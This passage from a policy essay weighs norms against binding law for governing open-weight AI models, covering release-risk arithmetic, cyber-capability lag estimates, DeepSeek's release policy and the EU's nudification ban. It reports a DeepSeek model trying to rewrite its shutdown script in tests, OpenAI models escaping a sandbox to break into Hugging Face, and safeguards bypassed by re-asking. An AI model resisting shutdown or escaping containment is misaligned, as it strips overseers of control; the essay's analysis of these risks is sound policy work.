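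Influence can also make a release more likely, because a developer who expects a rival to publish anyway has less reason to wait. Liang and colleagues described a collective action problem in their proposal for a review board, in which organisations invest too little in responsible AI because they have strong economic reasons to move quickly. Once one developer has published a dangerous model, others can argue that their own releases add little risk, so the first breach may lead to many more.

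The formula also treats all developers as equally likely to publish. Suppose 999 of them never would, and one has a 50 per cent chance of doing so. The average p is then 0.05 per cent, and the formula gives a 39 per cent chance of a release, but the true chance is 50 per cent. If developers decide independently, differences between them always make the risk higher than the formula gives for the same average. Norms probably have the most effect on people who were already fairly careful. A community could therefore become much more responsible on average while the risk from its least careful member stayed the same.

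### What a delay is worth

Even if someone will eventually publish a dangerous model, a norm can delay it. If each of 1,000 developers has a 1 per cent chance per year of publishing one, the average wait for the first release is about five weeks, and halving each developer's chance lengthens it to about ten weeks. With 10 developers, halving the chance lengthens the wait from about ten years to twenty.

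Extra time is useful only if people can prepare. In computer security, defenders can use it to fix flaws and strengthen their networks before attackers get better tools. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that defenders have four to seven months before open models catch up with closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

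AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The models' safeguards barely hindered the testing. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but usually did it when the testers asked again.

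The estimate covers only hacking ability, and AISI did not claim that the lag would stay the same. In April, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made some of the largest advances AISI had ever measured, and AISI could not say when open models would match them. A later test by AISI and its American counterpart suggests that open models had not caught up by the summer. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, outperformed GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a lag of four to eight months for AI abilities in general, based on outside data.

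Norms in open communities probably explain little of this lag, since open developers trail mostly because they cannot yet build anything stronger. To make a difference, a norm of waiting would have to lengthen the delay. Even a few extra months would help people who patch software, but they would help someone whose photograph a stranger wants to alter much less, because she cannot protect herself in advance.

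### The view that norms are enough

One argument for relying on norms is that they can change quickly. Hugging Face built its first access gate within days of the GPT-4chan video, and Kuiken made a similar argument for iGEM, which can revise its rules during a competition. The European Union has moved more slowly. In July 2026, nine days before the first of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply, it published an amendment postponing the main deadlines to December 2027 and August 2028, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology news site.

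The Chinese company DeepSeek supplied a more ambitious example on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on releasing its models' weights. As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, the company will compare each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones. It will do so separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. The comparison determines what must happen before DeepSeek publishes the weights:

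| The new model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to or above leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing that the risk is safely below a critical level |

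DeepSeek will also test every model without the filters that protect its online service, because people who download the weights do not get those filters. In tests by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script 12 per cent of the time with the company's filters and 40 per cent of the time without them.

Because the policy compares models with each other, DeepSeek does not have to revise a fixed limit every few months. But the comparison also lets a single developer who ignores the norm weaken it for those who follow it. Suppose DeepSeek has a model slightly stronger than any open one, so the committee must approve its release. If a reckless rival then publishes a stronger model, DeepSeek's falls into the lowest category and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures, although it is as dangerous as before. EleutherAI's practice of releasing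 what others already had worked in much the same way.

DeepSeek will also be assessing its own models. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the committee will have at least seven members from the company's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, with outside experts when necessary. Liu doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Outsiders may find it hard to check whether DeepSeek does, because it has not promised to publish its full analysis of the strongest models. It has, however, promised to state in each model card which risks it assessed and why it decided to publish the model.

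A government can also act quickly against a company it can identify, if it already has the necessary powers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use two of its newest models. As Khawam recounts, Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers. If the models had been open-weight, the same order could have stopped Anthropic from distributing them further, but people who had already downloaded them would have kept their copies. By July, AFP's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* (2026) was reporting that the restrictions had increased the use of open models.

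### The view that norms prepare the ground for law

Laws are easier to write when people have already tried the rules. American officials could require researchers to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders partly because suppliers had been screening voluntarily for more than a decade. Communities can also discover which rules are unworkable before anyone is fined for breaking them.

The EU's AI Act relies on open developers' habit of publishing information about their models. Providers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from this requirement if the developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.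 The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on these duties as the provider of a new model only if, as a rule of thumb, the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Fine-tuning usually takes a tiny fraction of that. Most people who make derivatives, including uncensored ones, therefore have no duties as model providers, and the EU has in effect left norms to govern what they do.

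The Act's outright bans do apply to open systems, and on 2 December 2026 a new one took effect, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms. It covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, sets out when it applies:

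- A provider breaks the ban by offering a system whose purpose is to make such material.
- A provider also breaks it if people could foreseeably make the material without "significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards.
- Someone who uses a system breaks the ban only by using it in order to make the material.

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €200,000 would risk a fine of at most €14,000.

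This law followed norms that had largely failed. Hugging Face's rule on consent had not kept its site free of tools that digitally undress people. The ban also depends on consent, but that is an old legal idea that lawmakers did not need to take from a hosting platform.

Norms may matter more to how regulators apply the ban, because applying it means deciding which safeguards are reasonable. The law firm Paul Weiss advises developers of image, video and audio models to filter their training data and check user requests and model outputs. If careful developers already do these things, regulators can more easily expect them of others. Common practice would be a poor guide, though, since AI Forensics found that hardly any of the image tools on Hugging Face checked their output.

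Open-weight developers also have fewer safeguards to choose from, because people who download a model can leave out any filters. In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch (2026), a non-profit that studies automated decisions, warned that the ban could go too far for open-source AI. It wanted to protect developers from liability for other people's misuse if those developers had taken reasonable precautions and had not explicitly made such images easy to create. The final wording partly provides this protection, but it does not settle whether adding a small file that teaches an image generator someone's face is a "significant" modification, or whether a file of weights counts as an AI "system" at all.

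EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, accepted in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the harms were real but criticised lawmakers for rushing the ban. It thought they should have used the Act's own procedure for reviewing the list of prohibited practices. Lawmakers had moved faster than usual because the norms had not worked, which left them less time to resolve questions that matter to open developers.

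### The view that only binding rules can stop a defector

A law applies to people who never agreed to it and do not care about their reputation. Many open developers cannot sign an agreement, but governments can sign one and then pass laws that apply to everyone within their borders, including hobbyists who have never heard of the agreement.

This view gained urgency in July 2026. OpenAI was testing some of its models in an isolated environment when they escaped, reached the internet and used a previously unknown flaw to break into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days, according to *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026). The models were closed, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented the break-in. But many observers expected open models to reach similar abilities within three to six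 months, after which anyone could run one without OpenAI's controls.

The American government was already reported to be considering a ban on leading Chinese models when dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter defending open weights on 24 July. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both mostly offer closed models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, among them EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Unsloth.

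The text, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), concedes that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. The signatories nevertheless opposed a ban for several reasons:

- Defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.
- Many independent researchers can find faults that a single company would miss.
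- Closed models can also fail or fall into the wrong hands, and relying on a few of them makes each failure more serious.
- Early restrictions could reduce competition and drive developers abroad.

The break-in gave them a good example of the first point, because Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese open-weight model after a closed one refused to help.

The signatories asked the government for more computing power for researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and protections that address demonstrated harms. They made no promises about their own releases. They could have agreed, for example, to test models with the safeguards removed, as DeepSeek later said it would. Waiting for harm to be demonstrated before adding protections is also risky, because nobody can recall an open model once it is released.

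Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never supported a ban on open weights, but feared that powerful models would soon help people carry out cyber and biological attacks that are hard to defend against. He wanted governments to test every model above a certain level of ability before release, whether open or closed. He thought these tests should be used to determine whether open models are riskier and whether developers can reduce that risk.

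In principle this is a fair way to settle a factual dispute, but the standard for passing could decide the outcome in advance. If a model fails whenever someone can remove its safeguards, few capable open models would pass. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic's proposal would ban everything that makes such models good. He also pointed out that the company had never released an open-weight model. Both sides have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

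A binding rule would not eliminate the risk of a breach either. Among 1,000 developers, a law that prevented nine out of ten breaches would leave the same 63 per cent chance of a release as an equally effective norm. Three kinds of case are especially hard for the law to reach.

A court can punish only developers it can identify. Many people publish derivative models under pseudonyms, and a person who expects trouble can use a new account or share the file directly. Investigators may trace some of them, but usually after the model has spread.

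Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most capable open-weight models are Chinese. An American ban would stop American companies from publishing such models, but people elsewhere could still use the Chinese ones. China could do much more to restrict those models. Tech Policy Press argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights and must have considered the risk acceptable so far.

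A government can ban possessing or sharing a model, and hosts would then remove it, but officials would have to find every private copy to delete them all. A new law therefore does little about models already in circulation, though this matters less if newer models make them obsolete.

The First Amendment may also limit what Congress can require. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and that any licensing system should protect free speech either way. As of mid-October 2026, the United States had no general ban on Chinese open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases and technical defences against copying American models.

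An agreement between the United States and China would cover far more of the leading developers than either country's law. Hedlin thinks such an agreement would be easier to reach if both countries had strong open models, because each would be giving up something similar. If the United States had none, China might see American proposals as an attempt to hold back a competitor. This is plausible, but it would also mean more powerful open models were in circulation before any agreement existed.

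### The view that rules should bind the few who supply the rest

A compromise would put legal duties on hosts, computing providers and the makers of base models, and rely on norms for individuals. These businesses are few, easy to locate and able to pay fines. The weakest-link calculation also supports this approach, because the same tenfold improvement leaves a much smaller risk among 10 companies than among 1,000 individuals.

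Hosts are the easiest to regulate, but probably also the easiest to avoid. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to such material. Fake images of eight women were online, and 22 members appeared on pages that put their biographies or portraits next to links to AI tools. The EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, but most of this material was on small sites, many outside Europe.

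Shultz and colleagues therefore want to place duties on the companies that small sites depend on, such as payment providers, app stores, hosting companies and domain registrars. They also want search engines to drop every page of a website that the authorities have seized. Civitai banned models of real people under pressure from payment processors, which suggests that such companies can have a large effect. But they are less useful against people who share models for free, since no payment is involved.

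Governments could require computing providers to see a safety assessment before renting out enough hardware to train a leading model. Hedlin cites an estimate that 75 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. On that estimate, American rules would apply widely, but they would cover much less of China's own training and hardly any fine-tuning.

Rules for base-model makers look the most promising because they apply before anyone else has a copy. A government could require these companies to test a model without its safeguards, and to prevent or remove its most dangerous abilities before publishing it. Rules based on ability would not affect most small projects. A company that found the requirements too strict could still move abroad or stop publishing weights, so Hedlin suggests paying companies as well. The US government would promise a large sum to American developers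 whose open models met set standards of performance and safety. It could then share the resulting safety methods with China, much as it once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

Good rules for base models would also make it easier for norms among individuals to work. If a base model never learned dangerous knowledge, as in EleutherAI's filtering experiments, one careless fine-tuner could do less to undo the good done by careful ones. Filtering would still have its limits, and people could still use older base models or those from countries without such rules.
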